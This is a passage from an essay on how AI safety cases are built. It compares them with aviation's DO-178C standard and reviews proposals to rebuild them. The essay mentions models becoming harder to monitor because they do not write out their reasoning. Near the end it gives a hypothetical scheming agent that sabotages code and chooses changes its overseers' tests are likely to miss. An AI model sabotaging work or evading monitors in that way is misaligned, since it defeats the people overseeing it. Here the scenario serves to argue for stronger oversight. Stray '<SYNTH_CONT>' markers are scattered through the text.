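Safeguards might make up for some of these doubts, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. One reason is that they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to examine.

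Safeguards can also fail for ordinary reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that are supposed to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Until Anthropic noticed the gap, a statement that the classifiers were in place would have given readers too much confidence.

### Proposals to rebuild AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that most proposed safety cases for AI begin too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. In established practice, engineers begin by identifying hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, and use the analysis to change the design.

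For an AI model, that could mean changing the training data or methods to limit what the model learns about weapons, or considering, before anyone builds a new design, whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also think that having a careful organisation run a system matters more when the system is powerful and hard to understand. They object to treating organisational culture as relevant only to less capable systems.

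AI researchers originally justified safety cases partly by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers borrow the name but none of the techniques. Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases whom they mention, thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence, because writing a case for safety harms people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That describes the ideal fairly, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that people can have the technique available and still use it badly.

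In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a company under time pressure, with AI writing some of the documents, could produce a coherent safety case that nobody there really understands. They propose that the person who decides whether to approve a release also write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. Tests would show whether the decision-maker can explain and challenge the argument, predict how the system will behave, and revise their view. The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

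This is backing evidence for the decision, much as a tester's qualifications are backing evidence for a test. An executive could pass every test of understanding and still approve a dangerous model if the underlying evidence was poor. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios and found that it improved the analysis, but they did not give anyone the tests of understanding they had devised.

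Neither proposal supplies a failure rate. Both could make it easier to see which assumptions an outcome claim depends on, but it isn't yet known whether they would prevent harm.

### In place of DO-178C

Defenders of DO-178C can point to decades of airliner service under the standard and its predecessor, DO-178B, though it is uncertain how much the standards contributed to that record. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's experience with earlier models comes closest, but those models were less capable. A model that couldn't have caused a catastrophe provides little evidence about how a more capable one will behave.

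DO-178C also depends on a separate safety assessment, which identifies what the software must do and how dangerous its failure would be. An AI developer usually writes its own specification, chooses most of the tests and sets the thresholds. Outsiders have some influence. Clinicians checked OpenAI's guides, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies volunteered for that pilot, whereas an airliner's manufacturer can't skip the safety assessment.

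The two products also work differently. A reviewer can trace a requirement for the S18's brakes to particular lines of code, but no line of code in a language model implements "direct suicidal users to help". Training adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the model's responses tend to fit the guides, so reviewers have to rely far more on observing the model's behaviour.

Aviation regulators approve software for a specific product, while a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products. Barrett and colleagues imagine a company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They suggest that AI developers supply safety cases for their models that customers could include in the safety cases for their own products. They found that developers don't do this yet, although Google DeepMind has published an argument about scheming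 (a model secretly working against its users) that could serve as a starting point.

Suppose RobotCorp received such a case, with good evidence that the agent sabotages fewer than one code change in 10,000. If RobotCorp's own tests catch 99% of dangerous changes, fewer than one change in a million would be both sabotaged and missed, provided that sabotage is no harder to detect than an ordinary mistake. But a scheming agent that knew about the tests would choose changes the tests were likely to miss, so RobotCorp would need to measure how well its tests catch sabotage by people or AI systems trying to get past them.
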